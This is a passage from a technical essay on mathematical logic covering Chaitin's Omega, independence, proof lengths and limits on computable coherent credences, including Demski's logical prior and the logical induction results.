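*The Halting Probability Omega* concludes that adding the digits themselves as axioms is essentially the only way to determine them. Other axioms can also work. The axiom "K(rₙ) ≥ n" lets PA determine all but a constant number c of the first n digits, because it settles whether Ω exceeds any given binary fraction of up to n − c digits, which is a question about whether a particular search halts. But rₙ also takes about n bits to write down, so this axiom is no shorter than one that states the digits.

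We might hope to avoid this difficulty by generating axioms systematically, an idea Alan Turing studied in 1939. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be PA with the axiom "T₀ is consistent", let T₂ add "T₁ is consistent", and so on. Let T_ω contain the axioms of all these theories. Adding "T_ω is consistent" gives T_ω+1, and we can continue from there. Turing proved that each true Π1 sentence has a proof in some version of T_ω+1.

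There are many versions because the axiom "T_ω is consistent" must describe T_ω using a program that lists its axioms. Different programs can list the same axioms even when PA cannot prove that they do. Turing's method relies on this freedom to choose the program.

We can write a program G that lists the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and checks one more even number before moving to each new theory. If G ever finds a number that is not a sum of two primes, it adds the axiom "the theory that G lists is consistent". Kleene's recursion theorem lets G refer to itself. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, G never adds this axiom, and it lists exactly the axioms of T_ω.

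If we add the axiom "the theory that G lists is consistent" to T_ω, the new theory proves Goldbach's conjecture by contradiction. If the conjecture were false, G would find a counterexample, and the theory that G lists would contain an axiom asserting its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so the theory that G lists would be inconsistent, which contradicts the axiom we added.

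We learn nothing about even numbers from this proof. G correctly describes T_ω only if the conjecture is true, so we would already need to know that it is true to trust the new axiom. The same trick works for any true Π1 sentence, and no general method can tell the correct descriptions from the incorrect ones.

In 1962, Solomon Feferman replaced the consistency axioms with stronger ones. For each formula about numbers, he added an axiom that if the theory proves every individual instance, then all the instances are true. He showed that every true sentence of arithmetic is provable in some theory in a progression of this kind, including the sentences that give the correct value of each digit of Ω. But in the same year, Feferman and Clifford Spector showed that some paths through the progression leave a true Π1 sentence unproved, even if we follow them as far as the construction allows.

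This is compatible with the limit on formal theories, because the limit applies to each theory in the progression separately. To settle a million digits, we need a theory whose shortest description has about a million bits, up to a constant, and most of those bits must come from our choice of path. The rule for extending a theory is simple and mechanical, but nothing in the progression helps us choose the path.

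### Running programs for longer

Some evidence bears on these questions. As we run more programs for longer, every digit of the running total that approaches Ω eventually reaches its correct value and stays there. Ω is therefore limit computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that change only finitely often and end at the right value, though it need not signal when the last change has happened.

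The first n digits of the running total form a number that never goes down, so they can change at most 2^n − 1 times, which is 1,023 for the first ten digits. BB(n) is limit computable too. We run all n-state machines side by side and use the length of the longest run that has ended so far as our guess. The guess is correct from step BB(n) onwards.

By 1989, the best guess for BB(5), the longest halting run found by then, was already correct, 35 years before the proof. If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove the value of BB(215), but running every 215-state machine and guessing in the same way would eventually give the correct value, and the guess would never change after that.

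Not every undecidable family has such a procedure. Joseph Shoenfield proved in 1959 that a family is limit computable exactly when a program that can look up whether any given program halts can decide it. This excludes the family of questions about whether a program halts on infinitely many inputs, so any computable method of revising guesses fails to settle on the right answer to some of them. A typical sequence of coin flips is not limit computable either. *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* reports Denis Hirschfeldt's distinction between sequences that are truly random and those, such as Ω, that contain enough information to "fake" randomness. Ω passes every test for Martin-Löf randomness but fails some slightly stronger ones.

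The limit computation is consistent with the bound on log loss because a forecaster has to stop computing and give a probability for each digit. If we run the approximation for 2^(2^n) steps before recording its guess for digit n, the recorded guesses are computable, so in the long run only about half of them are right. The same is true of any other computable schedule. If one of these schedules always waited long enough, a program could use it to compute Ω, which is uncomputable.

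The running total also improves very slowly. *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* compares the error after n stages with the error after f(n) stages, where f is any computable function. With f(n) = 2^n, for example, the longer computation still leaves at least a fixed positive fraction of the earlier error, however large n is. Changing the universal machine makes little difference, because the ratio of the remaining errors for any two versions of Ω approaches a fixed positive number. By contrast, when a program approximates a nonrandom number from below, its error becomes negligible compared with Ω's.

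*Incompleteness, Complexity, Randomness and Beyond* notes that only an initial run of 1s in the running total may give exact digits of Ω. If the total begins 0.111, those three digits are final, because Ω is less than 1 and the total never goes down. To confirm any other digits, we need a proof that the programs still running will contribute too little to change them.

We also cannot guarantee a late enough stopping time just by choosing a huge number. Suppose the first n digits of the running total are correct after t stages. A program containing t and n could run the approximation for t stages and print those digits. But the first n digits of Ω have complexity of at least about n, so t has complexity of at least about n − 2 log₂ n, up to a constant. Shen uses the same argument for the time needed to find the complexities of all n-bit strings. For 20,000 digits, every sufficient t has a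 complexity of nearly 20,000 bits, up to a constant. A number such as 10^(10^100) has a very short program, so it is too small once n is large enough, and the same is true of any larger number with a short program.

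## Can a reasoner tell "not settled yet" from "never to be settled"?

A reasoner who runs a program cannot always know how long to wait for it to halt, and the same is true of a search for a proof. Suppose we list the theorems of a theory T until a sentence φ or its negation appears. The search ends if T settles φ and goes on forever if φ is independent of T. If neither φ nor its negation has appeared so far, that alone doesn't tell us which case we are in.

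In this section, T is a consistent formal theory at least as strong as PA.

### No program lists the independent sentences

A small change to Turing's argument shows that no program can decide which sentences T proves. Suppose a program H could. Then we could write a program D that uses H to check whether T proves "D halts". If H outputs yes, D enters a one-line infinite loop, and if H outputs no, D halts.

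If H answers yes, PA can prove that D enters the loop and never halts. T then proves both "D halts" and "D never halts", which is impossible because T is consistent. If H answers no, D halts, so PA proves that it halts and H's answer was wrong. Therefore H cannot exist.

No program can list the sentences independent of T, because we could use it to decide which sentences T proves, and no program can decide that. Every sentence is provable, refutable or independent. To find out whether T proves φ, we could run the program while listing the theorems of T, and wait until φ appeared in one of the lists or its negation appeared among the theorems.

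The same is true of halting questions alone, if T is sound. A program can list all the programs that T proves never halt. If it could also list the non-halting programs that T leaves open, it would list every program that never halts, and we could decide the halting problem.

A program can still list some of the independent sentences, such as those about padded copies of R, the program that searches T for a theorem about R itself. But any program that lists only independent sentences misses infinitely many of them. If it missed only finitely many, we could add those to its output and get a program that lists them all, which is impossible.

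This makes it hard to set the independent sentences aside. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) proposes a theory of fair bets on mathematical claims and restricts it to decidable problems, because a bet on a claim with neither a proof nor a refutation has no outcome. We can follow this restriction for a family with a known algorithm, such as the digits of π, but no program can sort arbitrary sentences into those that T settles and those that it does not.

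### A theory cannot certify its own independent sentences

In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, so a theory is consistent exactly when there is at least one sentence it does not prove (Chow 2018, *The Consistency of Arithmetic*). T can prove this equivalence. So if T proved "T does not prove φ" for even one sentence φ, such as 0 = 1, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

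T can prove conditional versions of these claims. For example, PA proves that if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove its own consistency. But PA does not prove the condition, that PA is consistent.

A consistent theory can also be wrong about what is provable, as PA is when we add the false axiom "PA is inconsistent".

### Certificates from other theories

Another theory S may be able to prove that φ is independent of T. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, which states that every infinite set of real numbers has the same size as either the set of whole numbers or the set of all real numbers. Gödel showed in 1938 that if ZF is consistent, ZFC does not refute the hypothesis. Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that, on the same assumption, ZFC does not prove it. Each proof gives a method for turning a contradiction in a larger theory into a contradiction in ZF, and PA can prove that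 the method works.

PA proves that if ZF is consistent, then the continuum hypothesis is independent of ZFC. To remove the "if", we need a theory that proves ZF consistent. We could add to ZFC an axiom that an inaccessible cardinal exists, which is an infinite size so large that ZFC cannot prove there is one. Or we could add "ZF is consistent" to PA.

To rely on the certificate, we have to believe that S is consistent. The claim that T does not prove φ is a Π1 sentence, so if S is consistent and at least as strong as PA, the certificate is correct. But S cannot prove its own consistency, and if S is inconsistent, it certifies every sentence as independent of T, including those T proves. Pudlák (2016) remarks in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* that a consistency proof is useless if it is carried out in a theory we did not already believe to be consistent.

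PA requires only modest trust, though some mathematicians have withheld it. Chow describes a 2010 lecture in which the Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky suggested that PA might be inconsistent. About a year later, Edward Nelson announced a proof that PA is inconsistent, but withdrew it after Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao found an error.

ZFC proves that PA is consistent by constructing the natural numbers and checking that they satisfy PA's axioms. Someone who accepts this proof must believe that every statement in the language of arithmetic is either true or false of those numbers, including statements that no program can check. In the 1930s, Gerhard Gentzen found a proof that assumes less. He used a weak theory of arithmetic and added the principle that certain decreasing sequences of finite expressions must end. The resulting theory and PA each prove something that the other does not.

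Chow argues that anyone who rejects all such proofs must give up a good deal of ordinary mathematics. For example, a standard system for computable mathematics can prove neither the consistency of PA nor the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, which is taught in a first course on analysis. Nobody has found a comparably modest consistency proof for ZF, so a certificate that the continuum hypothesis is independent of ZFC depends on trusting either ZF or a theory that goes beyond it.

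Even a reasoner that trusts S completely cannot use it to identify every sentence independent of T. A program can list the sentences that S proves independent of T, so there must be infinitely many other independent sentences whose independence S does not prove.

A certificate of independence also settles a halting question, since the program must then run forever, but it does not determine the value of a digit of Ω.

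### How long can the shortest proof be?

A reasoner can't, in general, use a sentence's length to calculate how far to search before concluding that it has no proof, because no computable function of that length bounds the size of the shortest proof, as Pudlák notes in his handbook chapter *The Lengths of Proofs* (1998). With such a function, we could decide whether T proves φ by calculating the bound and checking every string up to that length. For example, if every theorem of up to 1,000 symbols had a proof of up to a billion, searching all proofs of up to a billion symbols would settle whether a 1,000-symbol sentence is provable.

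This is stronger than a fact that *Long and short proofs* attributes to Norwood, which is that for every N, infinitely many theorems have no proof of N or fewer symbols. Norwood's fact holds because only finitely many proofs are that short, and it would hold even if every theorem of n symbols had a proof of n² symbols.

Finite versions of the consistency statement are examples of short theorems with long proofs. Let Con(n) be the sentence "T has no proof of a contradiction with up to n symbols". If n is written in binary, Con(n) has only about log n symbols. T proves every Con(n), because we can check the finitely many possible proofs one at a time within T.

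Harvey Friedman proved in 1979 that T cannot prove Con(n) in fewer than n^ε symbols, where ε is a positive constant that depends on T. Buss (2021) sketches the argument in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*. Let G be a sentence stating that G itself has no T-proof of m or fewer symbols. If G had such a proof, T could verify it line by line and so refute G, using at most about m^k symbols for some constant k. T would then prove both G and its negation, but T is consistent, so G has no proof of m or fewer symbols.

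Most of this argument can be carried out in T. Con(n) is the statement that T has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols. When n is about m^k, T has a short proof that Con(n) implies G, so adding a few lines to any proof of Con(n) gives a proof of G. Every proof of G has more than m symbols, so the shortest proof of Con(n) has at least about m, or n^(1/k), symbols.

In 1986, Pudlák proved that T can prove Con(n) without checking every possible proof. A proof of up to n symbols contains only formulas of up to n symbols, and T can define truth for formulas of limited complexity. T can then show that every line of such a proof is true, so no line is a contradiction. For theories such as PA and ZF, the length of this argument in symbols is polynomial in n. The table shows the length of a proof of Con(n) by method and theory.

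| Where the proof takes place | Length of the proof |
|---|---|
| In T, checking every possible proof | Exponential in n |
| In T, using the shortest proof | At least n^ε, and at most polynomial in n for PA, ZF and similar theories |
| In suitable theories with finitely many axioms, if a proof may give a name to an object it has shown to exist | Between about n/(log n)² and about n |
| In a theory that proves "T is consistent" | About log n |
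| In a theory much weaker than T | More than any polynomial in n, according to an unproved conjecture |

For n = 10^100, the numeral in Con(n) has 333 binary digits. With the bounds in the third row, the shortest proof in T has roughly 10^95 symbols or more, ignoring a constant factor. A theory that proves "T is consistent" only has to substitute 10^100 into that general statement. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out that the lower bound is exponential in the length of the sentence and implies Gödel's second theorem. If T proved its own consistency, it could prove each Con(n) by substitution in about log n symbols, which is fewer than n^ε once n is large.

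### Gödel's speed-up theorem

The last two theories differ in what they can prove, but the gap in proof length concerns sentences that both prove. Gödel announced a general theorem about such gaps in 1936. He compared PA with second-order arithmetic, which also covers sets of numbers, and arithmetic of each higher order with the next. He claimed that, for any computable function f, some theorem of the weaker theory has a proof of some number of steps s in the stronger theory, but no proof of f(s) or fewer steps in the weaker one.

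Gödel gave no proof. According to Buss, Andrzej Mostowski in 1952 and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski in 1971 proved versions that count symbols instead of steps. Counting steps is harder because a single step may contain an enormous formula. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof of Gödel's claim about steps for arithmetic with its usual symbols for addition and multiplication. It also showed that, for each pair of theories, the stronger theory proves infinitely many theorems within a fixed number of steps, while no fixed number is enough to prove them all in the weaker theory.

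When proof length is measured in symbols, a simple argument shows that adding even one unprovable axiom α to T produces this speed-up. Suppose instead that, for some computable f, whenever the enlarged theory proves a theorem of T in s symbols, T proves it in at most f(s). For any sentence ψ, the enlarged theory has a short proof of "α or ψ", because α is an axiom. So if T proves "α or ψ", it has a proof no longer than a bound we can calculate, and we can determine whether T proves it by checking every proof up to that bound.

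But T proves "α or ψ" exactly when T with the axiom "not α" proves ψ. That theory is consistent because T does not prove α, and we have seen that no program can decide what such a theory proves. So f cannot exist. The random axioms of the previous section can also shorten proofs, but no computable function bounds how much the axiom α shortens them.

Most sentences known to need such long proofs are artificial. In 1998 Pudlák wrote that it was a very distant goal to prove that a conjecture such as P ≠ NP has no short proof in ZF. Friedman found a less artificial example, a special case of a theorem about finite trees. PA proves it, but every proof in PA has at least as many symbols as an exponential tower of a thousand 2s. Second-order arithmetic has a short proof. A reasoner who finds no proof of a sentence in PA may therefore need a new axiom even when PA proves the sentence.

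### Can we at least rule out short proofs?

No reasoner could read a proof of 10^95 symbols, so a bounded reasoner might ask only whether φ has a proof of up to n symbols, for some practical n. A program can always answer this by checking every string up to that length. But the number of strings grows exponentially with n, so there are far too many to check even when n = 1,000.

In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel considered whether some machine could do much better. If the time needed grew only like n or n², he wrote, we could choose n so large that "it makes no sense to think more about the problem" when the machine found nothing. Such a machine could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, except for the choice of axioms. Gödel thought such slow growth was entirely possible. It would imply that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt but nobody has ruled out.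 Buss has proved only that the time must grow at least in proportion to n. He also argues against Gödel's possibility, but he assumes that mathematics is inherently difficult for people and machines working together, and someone who took the possibility seriously could reject that assumption.

With Gödel's machine, the reasoner would still have to choose n. If the machine found nothing, the reasoner would know that φ had no proof of n symbols or fewer, but φ might still have a longer one.

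Someone else might do the search and give the reasoner a short certificate that it found nothing. Monroe (2023), in *Ruling Out Short Proofs of Unprovable Sentences is Hard*, gives reasons to doubt that short certificates exist. He assumes a widely believed conjecture that no proof system for propositional logic is optimal. A system is optimal if its proofs are never more than polynomially longer than those of any other system. It follows from the conjecture that for every theory S there is a stronger theory T such that, for every sentence φ that T does not prove, the S-proofs that φ has no T-proof of up to n symbols grow faster than any polynomial in n.

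This is because a contradiction in T leads to a proof of φ in a few more lines. A certificate that rules out proofs of φ therefore also rules out slightly shorter contradictions, and the conjecture implies that S cannot do this efficiently. By Chaitin's theorem, T cannot prove that any particular sufficiently long string is incompressible by half, although nearly all of them are. So for nearly every long string, even short proofs of this would be hard to rule out in S.

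Monroe explains that S and T must be different theories because a theory that proved it lacked short proofs of φ would prove its own consistency. This applies only to a single proof that covers every length. Pudlák's upper bound shows that PA can rule out contradictions one length at a time, using proofs of polynomial length.

Whether T can do the same for other sentences is partly open. In *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017), Freund and Pakhomov discuss whether T has polynomial-length proofs that T plus the axiom "T is consistent" has no proof of a contradiction within n symbols, which amounts to ruling out short T-proofs that T is inconsistent. Logicians expect that T lacks these polynomial-length proofs, but proving this would also prove P ≠ NP. Freund and Pakhomov show that PA does have polynomial-length proofs of this kind when the added axiom is a weaker form of consistency that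 PA still cannot prove.

Chow considers a sceptic who trusts only a weak theory and wants to know whether looking for a contradiction in PA is a waste of time. If the conjectures are right, any proof she accepts can rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself, so she could read the whole proof and still have reason to keep looking.

### Rules for stopping a search

An ideal rule for abandoning the search for a proof or refutation of φ would stop every hopeless search and never stop one that would succeed. No program can implement such a rule. If one could, we could apply it to all sentences in parallel and list the independent ones by writing down each sentence whose search it stopped.

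A computable rule must therefore make infinitely many errors of at least one kind. If it never stops a search that would succeed, it leaves infinitely many hopeless searches running. If it stops every hopeless search, it also stops infinitely many that would have succeeded. If there were only finitely many exceptions in either case, we could store them in a table and decide which sentences T proves.

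A reasoner can avoid abandoning any search by dividing its time among all of them. It could give the first search half of its steps, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. If the third search needs 1,000 steps, it finishes after about 8,000 steps in total. Every search that would succeed eventually does, and no hopeless search takes more than its fixed share. But the twentieth search runs about a million times slower than it would alone, so the order matters a lot when total time is limited. Evidence about how long similar programs usually run may help the reasoner choose the order, but it can't provide a perfect rule for when to stop a search.

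We could also guess that φ is independent until a proof or refutation appears. This guess changes at most once and is eventually right for every sentence, so independence is limit computable. If φ is independent, the guess is right from the start, but nothing ever confirms it.

### A search with a fixed budget

Suppose a reasoner is trying to determine whether each of four programs halts. It has an unrealistically large amount of compute, enough to check every PA-proof of up to a million symbols. A short program can in principle compute a googolplex, which is 10^(10^100).

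| Program | What the reasoner finds | Does PA settle the question? |
|---|---|---|
| A counts to 4,000 and halts | A proof that A halts | Yes |
| B looks for positive whole numbers a and b with a² = 2b² | A proof that B never halts | Yes |
| C looks for a contradiction among PA-proofs of up to a googolplex symbols, halts if it finds one, and otherwise enters a loop | Nothing | Yes |
| D looks for a contradiction among all PA-proofs and halts if it finds one | Nothing | No, if PA is sound |

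If each of A's steps takes about 100 symbols to verify, the proof that A halts has about 400,000 symbols. The proof that the square root of 2 is irrational shows that B runs forever, which running B could never show, and PA can express that proof in well under a million symbols.

C never halts, and PA can prove this because C's search is finite. But by Friedman's bound, the shortest proof has at least googolplex^ε symbols. If ε were 0.01, that would be 10^(10^98). D also never halts, but PA cannot prove it. C and D differ by a few lines, and the reasoner's searches give the same result for both. Raising the budget from a million symbols to a number with a million digits would not change any entry in the table.

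A rule that abandons every proof search after a million symbols is right about D and wrong about C. The mistake about C is harmless, since nobody could ever write the proof down. But the rule also gives up on a program whose shortest proof has 1,000,001 symbols, and that mistake could matter because the proof is short enough to write down.

If the reasoner adds the axiom "PA is consistent", it quickly proves that neither C nor D halts. ZF proves this too, and proves that PA cannot settle D, so a reasoner that trusts ZF can stop looking for a PA-proof about D. But we can write new versions of C and D that search for contradictions in ZF, and a reasoner that uses only ZF cannot tell those two apart within its budget either.

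## What limits does unprovability place on credences themselves?

A reasoner whose proof searches find nothing can still hold a credence. It might be 99 per cent sure that neither C nor D in the last example ever halts, and revise that figure as it learns more. But no program's credences can obey all the rules we would like, for reasons similar to why no program can decide what PA proves.

Let P assign a credence to every sentence in the language of arithmetic. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, call P coherent relative to a theory T if it meets two conditions:

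- Every theorem of T has credence 1.
- If T proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

It follows that P(φ) and P(not φ) add to 1, and that P(ψ) is at least P(φ) whenever T proves "if φ, then ψ". Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that coherent credences correspond to weighted mixtures of completions of T. For example, if the completions of PA that contain "PA is consistent" have a total weight of 0.9, the credence in that sentence is 0.9. Only sentences independent of T can have credences strictly between 0 and 1.

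### No program can compute coherent credences

Suppose P is coherent relative to PA. If a program could calculate P(φ) to any accuracy for every sentence φ, we could use it to build a completion of PA.

We go through all sentences in order and accept or reject each one. Let C be the conjunction of our decisions so far, and suppose P(C) is positive. For the next sentence φ, P(C and φ) + P(C and not φ) = P(C), so at least one of the two terms is positive. We calculate both more and more accurately until we can tell that one is positive, then add the corresponding φ or "not φ" to C.

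We keep the credence of C, the conjunction of the sentences accepted so far, above 0, so C never contradicts PA. We also accept every theorem φ of PA, because P(C and not φ) = 0. Our decisions therefore form a complete and consistent extension of PA that a program can compute. No such extension exists, because a program D could look up whether the extension contains "D halts" and do the opposite. PA would then prove that D did the opposite, so the extension would contradict PA.

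A more direct version of this argument does not need the addition rule. Let D be a program that calculates P("D halts") to within 0.1, enters a loop if the result is at least 0.5, and halts otherwise. If D loops, PA proves that it never halts, although the credence in "D halts" is at least 0.4. If D halts, PA proves that too, although the credence is at most 0.6. So any computable credences give some theorem of PA a credence of at most 0.6 or some sentence refutable in PA a credence of at least 0.4.

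Being unsure of the axioms does not help either. Robinson arithmetic, a very weak theory without induction, has finitely many axioms, so we can write them as one sentence. Suppose P is computable, coherent relative to pure logic, and gives this sentence a positive credence, however small. Then the same procedure, starting with this sentence as C, would produce a computable completion of Robinson arithmetic, and none exists. A computable and coherent reasoner would therefore have to give credence 0 to this sentence, which states basic facts of addition and multiplication.

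### Demski's prior

A program can still produce estimates that converge to coherent credences, which makes the credences limit computable. *Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) constructs a prior of this kind, where a prior is the set of credences a reasoner holds before it learns any evidence.

Demski's prior comes from a random process. We generate sentences from a simple grammar by choosing each symbol with a fixed probability, so short sentences come up more often than long ones. We keep each sentence unless it contradicts the ones we have already kept, and continue forever. The credence in φ is the probability that we ever keep φ. To make PA's axioms certain, we also discard any sentence that contradicts PA together with the sentences we have kept.

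These credences are coherent. A theorem of PA never contradicts the sentences we have kept, and the grammar will eventually generate it, so its credence is 1. If φ is independent of PA, the sentences we keep will eventually rule out either φ or its negation, and we then keep the other when the grammar next generates it.

We can't run this process exactly, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski's algorithm for estimating P(φ) works in rounds:

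1. In round t, start with an empty list and draw random sentences.
2. After adding each sentence, spend t units of time looking for a contradiction in the list. If one turns up, remove the latest sentence.
3. Stop the round when the list includes φ or its negation, and record which.
4. Take the share of rounds so far that ended with φ as the estimate.

In early rounds, the list may contain contradictions that the search has missed. But every contradiction has a finite proof, so these errors become rarer as t grows and the estimate converges to P(φ).

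The prior never assigns credence 0 or 1 to a sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute. If φ is such a sentence and has a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn first, its credence is at least one in a million. Its negation also has some chance of being drawn first, so the credence in φ stays below 1.

The exact credences that Demski's prior assigns mean little, because they depend on how briefly the grammar can express each sentence. The prior also learns poorly from statistics. *Results from MIRI's December Workshop*, on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example. Suppose we learn that exactly 90 per cent of the numbers up to 10^100 have some property Q, and we pick an arbitrary number n in that range. We would expect a credence of 0.9 in "n has Q", but the prior gives about 0.5, because the sentence and its negation are about equally likely to be drawn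 and neither contradicts the 90 per cent figure.

Convergence to coherent credences also does not constrain the credences at any particular stage. A program could give credence 1 to both "f(7) = 0" and "f(7) = 1" until it had calculated f(7), and still be coherent in the limit. *Inductive Coherence* modifies Demski's algorithm to correct some of these errors earlier. Suppose a fast program lists groups of three sentences, and PA proves of each group that exactly one is true. The modified algorithm's credences in the nth group, at stage n, add up to nearly 1 once n is large, even if the proofs are far too long to find by then.

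### Gaifman's condition

Gaifman proposed a further condition in 1964. The credence in "every n has property A" should equal the limit of the credences in longer and longer finite conjunctions:

P(for all n, A(n)) = lim P(A(0) and A(1) and … and A(n)), as n goes to infinity.

Coherence requires only that the credence in a general claim be no greater than the limit of the credences in the conjunctions of its first n instances. The stronger condition that the two be equal is attractive because it lets a reasoner learn the general claim from its instances. Suppose the general claim has credence 0.3 and the credences in the conjunctions fall towards 0.3. After we observe the first n instances, the credence in the general claim is 0.3 divided by the prior credence in their conjunction, and this rises towards 1 as n grows. If the credences in the conjunctions fall only to 0.5, the credence in the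 general claim never exceeds 0.6, however many instances we check.

Demski acknowledges that his prior does not meet the condition. PA proves each statement of the form "the first n PA-proofs contain no contradiction", so every finite conjunction of these statements has credence 1. But "PA is inconsistent" is consistent with PA, so the grammar might generate it first, and the credence in "PA is consistent" stays below 1. Demski remarks that this fits first-order logic, in which PA is written. In that logic, no set of instances contradicts the claim that a counterexample exists.

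No credences that are both coherent and limit-computable can meet the condition throughout arithmetic. A Π2 ("pi-two") sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", where a finite calculation can check R for any two numbers. Examples are "program p halts on every input" and the twin prime conjecture, "above every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2". The negation of a Π2 sentence is a Σ2 sentence, which has the form "there is an x such that R(x, y) is false for every y".

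If a Π2 sentence is true, each of its instances is a true Σ1 sentence, which PA proves. Every finite conjunction of these instances therefore has credence 1, and by Gaifman's condition so does the whole sentence. The condition also gives credence 1 to every true Π1 sentence, because PA proves its instances by calculation. Every false Π2 sentence has credence 0, because its negation is a true Σ2 sentence, which follows from a true Π1 sentence and so has credence 1. The argument extends one quantifier at a time to every sentence of arithmetic, so P gives credence 1 to exactly the true ones.

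If a program's estimates converged to P, we could guess "true" whenever the current estimate was above 1/2, and our guess would eventually be right and stay right for every Π2 sentence. But "program p halts on infinitely many inputs" is a Π2 sentence, since it means that for every number, p halts on some larger input. Shoenfield's theorem implies that no computable method of revising guesses ends up right for every program p, so no program's estimates converge to P.

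In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) keep Gaifman's condition and give up approximation. An interpretation gives every symbol a meaning and so makes every sentence true or false. They allow only interpretations in which any two different functions differ at some argument that the language can name. If a general claim is false in one of these interpretations, it has a counterexample that the language can name. One way to get suitable credences is to list the sentences that are true in at least one allowed interpretation, choose one such interpretation for each sentence, and give the choices weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The credence in a sentence is the total weight of the chosen interpretations in which it is true.

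Every sentence on the list then has a positive credence, but some consistent sentences are not on it. Demski's prior satisfies a stronger rule, that every consistent sentence should have a positive credence. Hutter and colleagues show that this rule conflicts with Gaifman's condition. For example, the conjunction of enough axioms of arithmetic with "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, but no ordinary numeral names a proof of a contradiction in PA, so under Gaifman's condition the conjunction must have credence 0.

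If we stay in the language of arithmetic and give PA's axioms credence 1, the only allowed interpretation is the ordinary natural numbers. Every true sentence then gets credence 1 and every false one gets 0, and no program can approximate these credences.

### Certainty about Π1 sentences alone

We might require only that the credence in every true Π1 sentence converge to 1. A reasoner that achieved this would become more and more confident that PA is consistent, that ZF is consistent (if it is), and that any given program runs forever (if it does).

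Coherent, limit-computable credences still cannot meet this condition. If they could, a program able to look up halting answers could calculate their limits to any accuracy and, by accepting and rejecting sentences as before, produce a completion of PA that contains every true Π1 sentence. Now let D look up halting answers too. D uses only finitely many of them, and each is either a theorem of PA or a true Π1 sentence, so the completion contains them all. It would therefore contain both a true sentence about what D does and that sentence's negation, which is impossible because a completion is consistent.

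Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that weaker coherence rules lead to a different failure. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), if a reasoner's credences obey some plausible rules and converge to 1 on true Π1 sentences, then its credences in some short, true Π2 sentences must converge to arbitrarily low values. For some of these sentences, the limit is exactly 0.

We can prove this with two rules: "there is an x with property A" is at least as credible as any of its instances, and the credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1. Let φ be the sentence "p halts on every input", where p is a program that refers to the reasoner's credence in φ, as Kleene's recursion theorem allows. On input k, p checks the reasoner's credence in φ at each stage from k onwards and halts if it finds one that is at most 1/k.

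Suppose φ were false. Then p would run forever on some input, say 50. "p never halts on input 50" would be a true Π1 sentence, so the credence in it would converge to 1. By the first rule, the credence in "there is an input on which p never halts" would also converge to 1. By the second rule, the credence in φ would then converge to 0. But then, for every k, the estimates would eventually fall below 1/k, so p would halt on every input, which contradicts the assumption that φ is false.

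So φ is true. For every k, the credence in φ is at most 1/k at some stage k or later. Since the credences converge, their limit must be 0. The reasoner becomes practically certain that p fails to halt on some input, even though p halts on every input.

The failure also affects sentences that do not mention the reasoner. If a program p halts on only finitely many inputs, the Π2 sentence "p halts on infinitely many inputs" is false, and by the two rules its credence converges to 0. If the credence converged to at least 0.01 whenever the sentence was true, we could guess "true" whenever the current credence was above 0.005, and our guess for each p would eventually be right and stay right. No computable method can do this, so some true sentences of this kind have limiting credences below 0.01. The same argument works for any positive threshold.

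*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) concludes that computable approximation, coherence in the limit and Gaifman's condition for Π1 sentences cannot all hold. It gives up Gaifman's condition, as Demski's prior does, so some true generalisations, such as the consistency of PA, remain permanently in doubt. This seems milder than a credence of 0 in a truth, which conditioning on evidence can never raise.

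### The order of proofs

A Bayesian reasoner might start with computable credences and condition on each theorem as someone proves it. The starting credences cannot be coherent relative to PA, so we require coherence only for "and", "or" and "not". The reasoner treats a sentence that begins with "for all" or "there is" as a single unit, much as Garber treated "h entails e". We can check every constraint of this kind with a truth table, so computable credences can satisfy them all.

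Demski showed in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that someone can push such a reasoner's credence in an unsettled sentence close to 0, then close to 1, and back again, just by choosing the order in which it learns proved theorems. Similarly, a mathematician may find the axiom of choice less likely after learning that it implies a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces that reassemble into two balls of the original size.

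Suppose the reasoner's credence in A is 1/2. We first need a theorem B to which the reasoner gives a credence of at most 1/2 given A. Write a program D that calculates the reasoner's credence in "D halts" given A, loops forever if that credence is above 1/2, and halts otherwise. Let B be "D loops forever" in the first case and "D halts" in the second. In both cases, PA proves B, and the reasoner's credence in B given A is at most 1/2.

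Since B is a theorem, so is "if A, then B", and we tell the reasoner this implication. Conditioning on it rules out the cases where A is true and B is false, which make up at least half of the reasoner's credence in A. All the cases where A is false remain. The odds of A therefore fall from 1:1 to 1:2 or lower, so the credence in A is at most 1/3. The new credences are also computable, so we can find another theorem and repeat. After ten implications, the odds are at most 1:1,024.

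Applying the same method to "not A" raises the odds again, at least doubling them with each implication. About twenty further implications would raise odds of 1:1,024 to 1,024:1. The reasoner learns something true at every step, yet it may become almost sure of a sentence that someone later refutes.

The theorem requires the starting credences to be computable, coherent for "and", "or" and "not", and above 0 for every theorem. The swings also end if the credence in A reaches exactly 0 or 1. This can't happen for every sentence, because a program could then tell the theorems from the refutable sentences by waiting to see which value each reached, and the program D shows that no program can do this. So for some sentences, the swings can continue forever. Demski credits this version of the proof mainly to Scott Garrabrant. His own version concerns a reasoner that conditions on "B is provable"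 instead of on B, with much the same result.

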